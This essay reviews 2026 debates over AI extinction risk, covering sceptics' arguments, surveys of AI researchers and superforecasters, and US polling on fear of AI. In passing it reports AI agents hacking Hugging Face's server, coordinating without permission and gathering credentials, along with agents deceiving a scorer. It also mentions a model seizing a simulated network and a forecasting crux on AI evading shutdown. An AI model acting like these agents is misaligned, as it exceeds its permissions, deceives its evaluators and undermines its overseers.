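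Josh Marshall, who founded the American political site Talking Points Memo, is also unpersuaded, and he is especially impatient with percentage estimates of the risk. In the site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he compares them to start-up pitches, in which young founders promise enormous profits because investors need only one of them to be right. In his view, lab staff sort themselves into "under 10%" people and "over 10%" people with no method behind either figure. Even so, Marshall warns his mostly left-leaning readers against dismissing the fears automatically, because he thinks the labs are rushing ahead with a technology that often does things they did not intend.

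LeCun attributes the fear to effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned with risks from AI. He told Forlini that its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia", and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". These insults don't show whether the fear is justified. The science writer Philip Ball makes a more useful point in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that most predictions from people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. Rutger Bregman's comparison of forecasting records suggests the opposite, but it covered predictions of what AI would be able to do, not whether it would kill anyone.

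Alexander pointed out in October that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried. That weakens the suspicion that lab staff have talked one another into a panic, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because a professor of machine learning is no more likely than an engineer at OpenAI to know how a war between humans and machines would go.

The objection about expertise applies to some parts of the argument for doom much more than others. Lab staff are among the best judges of how fast models are improving and whether training gives them the goals developers intended, but they are poor judges of what an army or a public health service would do in an emergency. A figure such as Hubinger's depends on both kinds of judgement, so the sceptics have good reason to discount it, but they have much less reason to discount a lab's report that its agents deceived a scorer.

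Marcus and his fellow sceptics have no obvious authority on war by his standard either. He is a cognitive scientist, LeCun and Kaplan are computer scientists, and Pinker is a psychologist. The labs have also consulted people with the right knowledge of biology, such as the Deloitte biosecurity staff who questioned Claude Opus 4. Their mixed findings are much better evidence about one possible route to catastrophe than anyone's estimate of the overall chance, and they are considerably less alarming than some of those estimates.

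### Are people the greater danger?

Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but argues that problems with AI often come from people overrating AI. He writes that the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran, and as a result bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. Israeli officers have testified that they felt morally absolved of civilian deaths because a machine had picked the target. The insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims.

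In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) points to harm from a chatbot that was too helpful. In February 2026, a shooter in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed two family members, then five students and a teacher at a school. Marx recounts that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of violent scenarios but decided not to tell the authorities. The shooter used a second account for eight months, and according to Mother Jones, ChatGPT helped plan the attack. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits.

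Franzen worries most about people who use AI to oppress or kill other people. He says he consistently votes Democratic but agrees with President Trump about extinction. However, he thinks the Trump administration has provided the clearest evidence of the real danger. Marcus worries about the companies' power. He argues that ten years of doom talk have made the leading labs richer, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. He adds that the doomers may have raised close to a billion dollars for safety work without producing a solution anyone has put into practice.

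ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that investment. But the harms that Grossman and Marx describe have already happened, and the case for preventing them doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

These harms also don't make a loss of control any less likely. Grossman's military examples resemble the route that Max Tegmark described in 2023, in which people hand decisions to machines until they are no longer in charge. An officer who feels that the machine made the choice has taken a step in that direction. Grossman and Tegmark would probably agree that a human should answer for such a decision, though for different reasons.

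The argument is stronger on what governments should do. An international ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would give states sweeping powers to monitor computing. Even in the happier ending of "AI 2027", a small committee ends up with enormous power over everyone else. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will see little reason to risk concentrating power in this way, while someone who puts the chance at one in three may think the risk worth taking. Not every proposal divides the two camps, though. Franzen rejects the fear of extinction but still sees great value in cooperation between companies and countries on AI safety.

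### Did the press repeat the companies' story?

The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks commentators accepted OpenAI's version of the Hugging Face attack much too easily. He collects some of the more excited reactions in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). An analyst saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages, a Time writer warned of AI forming societies of its own, and a widely cited blog post described several "civilizations" of agents. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu wrote that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents".

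Higgins is right that such language is exaggerated. A "civilization" involves much more than a message board that lasted less than a week. But the descriptions have some basis, since Cotra found that some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. Lieu's phrase sensationalizes that finding by suggesting devotion to a cause, which nobody has shown.

Higgins also overcorrects when he writes that the agents coordinated as their instructions required and that the word "hacking" is misleading. OpenAI had not allowed any of their communication, and taking full control of another company's server is hacking by any ordinary definition.

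Higgins's complaint about missing evidence is much stronger. The outside investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's inquiry was sound. Higgins wants to see the code and the agents' permissions, because without them it is hard to know which barriers the agents broke and which never existed. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction and agrees with Higgins about very little else, also complained that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' reasoning.

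Marx makes the broader accusation that journalists have been "mindlessly echoing" the heads of AI companies. In an earlier article for Zeteo, Marx warned readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

That last claim doesn't fit the history very well, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were telling the story before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Not all journalists just repeated what the companies told them, either. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings, and Marx's evidence about Tumbler Ridge came from the Wall Street Journal and Mother Jones. The sceptics also disagree about whom the story helps. Marx thinks it makes AI products look far more capable than they are, while LeCun told Forlini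 that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Marx's point about capability was also easier to make in 2023, before a British government body watched Mythos take over a simulated company network from start to finish and before AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The companies now have much less need to exaggerate, though they may still do so.

### What they concede, and what might move them

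Marcus has changed his emphasis more than his view of extinction. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the statement on extinction that followed about two months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He worried about elections and AI-made mayhem that might escalate into nuclear war. He thought such scenarios could be serious, but added, "Extinction? I don't know", as Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported. Two years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus told readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book neither to panic nor to dismiss it.

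By October 2026, Gary Marcus was predicting that AI would lead to deaths and arguing that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He thought Coxon had exaggerated how soon disaster might come, but called the account of the labs' thinking plausible and disconcerting. So Marcus now wants firm regulation of companies he considers dangerous, but he is at least as doubtful about extinction in the near future as he was in 2023.

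LeCun has conceded much less. Before the Munk Debate in 2023 he called language models intrinsically unsafe and bet that they would disappear within five years. His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). These are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun sees them as the alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in being right. He admits that the labs have built unsafe systems, but blames the builders and sees no threat to humanity.

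Pinker was already sceptical of doomsday scenarios in a 2018 book, and an exchange of open letters with Scott Alexander has not brought the two noticeably closer. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, Pinker (2026) accepted that the dangers of AI are real but suggested that doomerism may be counterproductive. He declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate for money because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable".

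These sceptics mostly argue against other people's forecasts and don't spell out what would change their own minds, but their arguments imply some tests. Marcus comes closest to naming one when he asks for a serious account of how a superintelligence would kill everybody. He may not get one soon, because Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict how it would happen. Laboratory tests could provide part of an answer if they showed that a model had clearly crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with novel biological weapons.

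LeCun's view would be hard to defend if agents broke out of a sandbox that independent security experts had judged sound. Franzen's would be weaker if more capable models proved no more likely to protect people, or if AI systems from different companies cooperated against their operators. Archer and Suhendra's view is harder to test, because they regard rogue AI as a contradiction and can treat any incident as another sign of limited intelligence. Higgins has asked only for the code and permissions from July, which OpenAI could publish at any time.

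## What do AI researchers and forecasters think, and have they moved?

Surveys are better evidence of what most AI researchers believe than the public arguments of sceptics and converts in 2026. The best come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In the first three rounds, the median researcher put the chance of something like human extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Professional forecasters have given much lower figures, and weeks of argument did little to close the gap.

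### Four surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts asks about disaster in two ways. In the older question, respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the project calls high-level machine intelligence. They then divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

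Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the question. In one, the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit. In another, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A version added in 2023 is like the first but covers only outcomes "within the next 100 years".

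The 2016 figures in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and most of the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 share is the one Alexander quoted in October. A dash means these sources don't give the figure.

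| Survey (respondents, response rate) | Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352, 21%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 (738, 17%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 (2,778, 15%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
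| 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024 (1,580, –) | Extinction or disempowerment | – | – | – | Over 50% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The middle 90 per cent of answers to the 2023 question without a time limit ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to a calculation in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Researchers disagree so much that "AI researchers think the risk is 5 per cent" is a poor summary of their views.

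### Which differences are real?

Some of the differences in the table can only come from wording. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet the median for loss of control was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

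The format of the question also affects the answers. The mean probability given to an "extremely bad" effect was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent when people were asked about extinction or disempowerment by itself, even though an "extremely bad" effect includes extinction and so should be at least as likely. Having to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes seems to lower the probability given to the worst one. Depending on the question, a journalist could accurately report from the 2023 survey that 38 per cent of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, or that 51 per cent do.

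The longest-running survey question asks how likely AI is to have an "extremely bad" effect. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But people tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent even when opinion shifts. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

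A ten-point fall is more than four times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance is a poor explanation. The fall also does not seem to come from the change in who was invited. AI Impacts wrote to authors from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. Dropouts are harder to rule out as a cause. In 2022, 27 per cent of respondents did not finish the survey, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. If less worried respondents were more likely to give up, the 2022 figure was too high.

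If the fall was real, it came at a surprising time. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed the letter calling for a pause, and the heads of three frontier labs signed the statement on extinction. Researchers also moved their forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but they did not become more worried about the worst outcome.

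Another team's survey is a further reason not to make much of small movements. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and of people recontacted after answering in 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 people took part and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. Differences between the samples or questionnaires are a likelier cause of the low figure than a real change in opinion, since it is hard to think of an event that would have more than halved researchers' concern by 2019 and restored it by 2022.

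Support for safety research has changed more clearly. In 2016, 49 per cent of respondents thought society should give it higher priority. The figure was 68 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and, according to Alexander, 72 per cent in 2024. Most of that rise had happened by August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and well before lab leaders signed the statement on extinction. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

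The 2024 survey may show a small rise in concern about extinction, or none. "Over half" is above the 47 per cent who gave at least 10 per cent in 2023 when the question had no time limit, but hardly different from the 51 per cent who did so when asked about loss of control. The researchers answered before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards and about two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their answers can't be a response to the events of 2026. They could be mistaken for one because the results came out in the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Alexander's guess that current numbers would probably be higher is reasonable, but the 2023 survey shows that dramatic news about AI doesn't always raise them.

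### Who answers, and what do they have in mind?

About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate concern. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that AI Impacts offered every participant $50. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and hardly anyone quit after starting.

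Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents called the topic a particular interest, so safety campaigners can't account for the median.

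In 2024 AI Impacts invited the thousands who had ignored the survey email to explain why. Only 12 did, too few to settle much, and two of them objected partly to the consequences they expected from such research. Some known gaps in the sample also skew the results in opposite directions. Women answered about two-thirds as often as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction.

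Critics have also objected to the choice of conferences. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have answered differently. The survey describes people who publish at the big technical venues, a large and important group but not everyone who studies AI. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on AI risk. Grace says money for surveys like this has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any funder.

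Another worry is that people who write "5 per cent" may mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues discuss a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents make this mistake on a large scale. Grace argues that someone who means one in a million would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. She may be right, but nobody seems to have tried the lightning example on AI researchers.

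It is also unclear which disaster respondents had in mind. The direct question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace concedes that extinction itself may account for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments. A headline that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent risk of extinction therefore overstates their answers.

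Their other answers suggest that most of them are not gripped by fear. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

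Grace and colleagues also listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave ten of them at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to gain power, the behaviour that the usual argument for doom depends on. Eighty-six per cent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, more than for any other danger in the survey. Seventy-three per cent said the same of dangerous groups having powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

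A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found similarly scattered worries among 272 experts, who each chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 per cent picked the concentration of power, which came second. These choices only rank the risks, so an expert could pick weapons and still think extinction almost impossible.

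### The superforecasters

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament to compare experts on various dangers with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Over about four months, participants made forecasts alone and then argued in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

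Grace and colleagues give the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters and 3 per cent among the AI experts, about eight times as high. That ratio is rough, because there were few AI experts and the plausible range for their median ran from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. The median was 2 per cent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 per cent among 15 experts on existential risk in general.

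These figures should be lower than those from AI Impacts, because they exclude disempowerment and stop at 2100. That leaves the question of which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and they had past cases as some guide. Questions about extinction have neither quick answers nor past cases to draw on. But the tournament also included short-term questions about AI, and the institute checked those forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

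Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent; AI reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

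This weakens the superforecasters' low estimate to the extent that it depended on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, including those not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who forecast well were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast badly.

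Conference authors also misjudged mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Researchers and forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon AI would gain new abilities. That record bears on the first step of the argument for doom, but their views on the later steps can't be checked in the same way.

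### What happened when the two sides kept talking?

The institute then tested whether more time and better arguments would reduce the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For several weeks in 2023 they read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100.

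Neither group's forecasts moved much. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that a leading AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap on average, because a sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent could become ten times as worried and still be at 1.2 per cent.

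That result suggests the incidents of 2026 are unlikely to end the argument. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered access and credentials, which is part of what the crux describes. But collecting credentials during a test falls far short of surviving while people try to switch the system off, and the two groups would still have disagreed widely even with clear proof of that ability.

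The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted major falls in population or very low well-being along with extinction. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent, so many sceptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do severe damage and whether the damage would amount to extinction.

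The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It is better evidence about why the disagreement lasts. The participants had spent weeks on the other side's case, so they can't have disagreed merely because they had never heard it.

Unfamiliarity may play a larger part among AI professionals in general. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about 10 per cent of those invited. They split roughly into those who saw AI as a tool and those who saw it as an agent. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main claims in the case for doom. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

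Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That might help, but worry could also be what leads people to read about AI safety in the first place. LeCun is a clear exception. He knew the idea well enough to debate it with Russell in 2019 and still rejected it.

### What did surveys measure in 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but before the break-ins came to light. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes their forecasts of when AI might outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

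If anything, the superforecasters expected this milestone slightly sooner than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they had thought extinction less likely than the experts had. But we can't infer someone's P(doom) from when they expect powerful AI, since a person who expects it in 2030 may think it safe and one who expects it in 2050 may think it will kill everyone.

The average expert on the panel predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" AI scenario. An early report appeared to show that experts gave the scenario itself a 23 per cent chance by 2030. The institute later corrected this, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* records. An expert who was certain the scenario would not happen, but thought that 23 per cent of colleagues would say it had, could have given the same answer.

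Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff see unreleased models, which may justify some of their confidence, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to choose to work at an AI company.

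This survey doesn't measure P(doom) either, since a Nobel-level discovery could be a cure for a disease. It can't show how many of Evan Hubinger's colleagues share his personal estimate, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 30 per cent chose "somewhat slower" and 5 per cent "much slower". The questions differ, so comparing the results can't show how much opinion moved. Researchers might also want a slowdown because of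 hacking or lost jobs rather than extinction risk.

None of these 2026 surveys repeated the extinction question. The latest round AI Impacts has published is from 2024, so its surveys can't show whether researchers' estimates rose after July 2026. Kauk put the exact extinction question to 241 language models that November. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. The models mentioned surveys, researchers or other experts in 18 per cent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating what people have written, including the published results of the AI Impacts surveys.

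## How has public concern about extinction from AI changed since 2023?

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans the same question about extinction from AI since April 2023. The share who were concerned fell by about ten points, then rose again, and in April 2026 it was almost the same as three years earlier. By September, liberals were much more worried than in 2023, but conservatives were not.

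To measure a change in concern, pollsters need to ask the same question in the same words at different dates. Few surveys about AI do this, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Several striking polls from September 2026 can't show a trend because they have no earlier results to compare with.

### The YouGov series

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". They can answer that they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The total in the table combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned answers. A dash means the table gives only the total.

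| Dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

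The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which had an unusually large sample. YouGov repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the late 2024 result. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the dates and sample size for March 2025, and YouGov (2025) describes the rise between March and June of that year. The most recent row is from YouGov's spring 2026 survey.

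A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is larger, because either poll could be off. Pollsters square the two margins, add them and take the square root, which gives about 5.5 points here.

By that standard, concern did fall at some point between November 2023 and December 2024, and it did rise by 8 points from March 2025 to April 2026. Most of that rise had happened by the end of June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The remaining 2-point rise by April 2026 could easily be due to chance, as could the 1-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026.

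The first two surveys in the series differed in design. In the first, the extinction question came after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". People complained that this might have frightened respondents, so YouGov ran the second survey a few days later with the pause question at the end. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and didn't ask respondents how concerned they were if they thought AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46 per cent.

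That result is reassuring, because the later surveys also differed in which questions came before the one on extinction. In 2026 it came near the end of a long questionnaire about AI, after items on deepfakes, weapons and machine consciousness. The share answering "not sure" also rose, from 13 per cent in the first survey to 18 per cent in April 2026. Among those with an opinion, 53 per cent were concerned in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2026, so the rise in "not sure" answers does not hide a change in concern.

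The answers measure how concerned people are about extinction, not how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned, and someone who puts it at 20 per cent but thinks extinction would be centuries away might not be.

### Younger and older Americans

Although the national total has held steady, concern has fallen among the youngest adults and risen among the oldest. In the second survey of April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The much bigger first survey had also found older people less concerned. Three years later the gap had disappeared, with 43 per cent of the youngest group and 44 per cent of the oldest concerned.

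These groups are small. If the 2023 survey included about 200 people in each, the margin of error on each change is around 12 points after accounting for weighting, the adjustment pollsters make so that a sample matches the population. The 17-point fall among young adults is clearly larger than that and the 14-point rise among older adults is slightly larger, but the national total alone shows neither change.

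### Liberals and conservatives

In September 2026 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that Americans had divided along political lines. The share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 per cent to 44 per cent.

Whether these changes are real depends on how many people were in each group. The standard error of a percentage *p* from *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large. Political groups in a YouGov survey of 1,100 people often have around 300 members; the spring 2026 survey, for example, had 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans. With 300 liberals in each survey, the margin on the change is

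1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/300 + 0.61 × 0.39/300) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points.

That slightly understates the uncertainty, because weighting makes a sample less precise. In the spring 2026 survey, weighting raised the national margin of error from about 3.0 points to 3.8. A similar adjustment here gives a margin of about 10 points. If the 2023 figures came from the survey of 20,810 people, the margin would be closer to 7.

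The 19-point rise among liberals is well outside any of these margins, and would be even with only 100 people in each group. The 1-point fall among conservatives is not a detectable change, but with a margin of 10 points, a real rise or fall of several points could have gone unnoticed. The two changes differ by 20 points, with a margin of about 14, so the divergence is real too.

With 300 people in each group, chance would produce a change this large less than once in 4,000 comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even if YouGov also compared people by income, region or sex and the headline went to whichever group moved most. A change in who calls themselves liberal is harder to rule out, because the surveys in this series do not follow the same people from one year to the next.

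The national total also depends on moderates and on people who don't place themselves on the scale, so the two figures alone aren't enough to calculate it. If about a quarter of adults are liberal, a 19-point rise among them would by itself add about 5 points to the national figure.

Another repeated question shows a similar division. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56 per cent in late 2024 to 44 per cent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The overall figure barely moved and stood at 46 per cent in August. The question measures trust in AI rather than fear of extinction, but the similar division makes the YouGov result less likely to be a fluke.

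YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September survey in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

### Broader worry about AI

Other long-running survey questions cover AI's effects on daily life or society. They do not measure concern about extinction, but they help show whether that concern changed on its own or along with people's general opinion of AI.

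The closest comparison comes from YouGov, which has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March 2025 and 47 per cent in June, and was 46 per cent in spring 2026. Concern about extinction rose similarly over the same period, from 36 per cent to 37, 43 and then 45 per cent.

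More specific worries also levelled off. The share very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 per cent in March 2025 to 63 per cent in June, and was still 63 per cent the following spring. So part of the recovery in concern about extinction may reflect a lower opinion of AI in general. Someone who has come to dislike AI may say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any danger a pollster mentions.

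The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
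| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The national figure rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since. The latest survey, conducted on 22–28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so even a fairly small national change would have been visible.

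Age again makes a big difference. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 points, reaching a majority for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell by 12 points, but this drop received much less attention.

Pew's results for young adults are also the best evidence that general worry about AI differs from fear of extinction. Over roughly the same three years, people under 30 became more concerned about AI in daily life but, by YouGov's figures, less concerned that it would end the human race. Jobs may now account for more of their worry. McClain and Park found that 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024.

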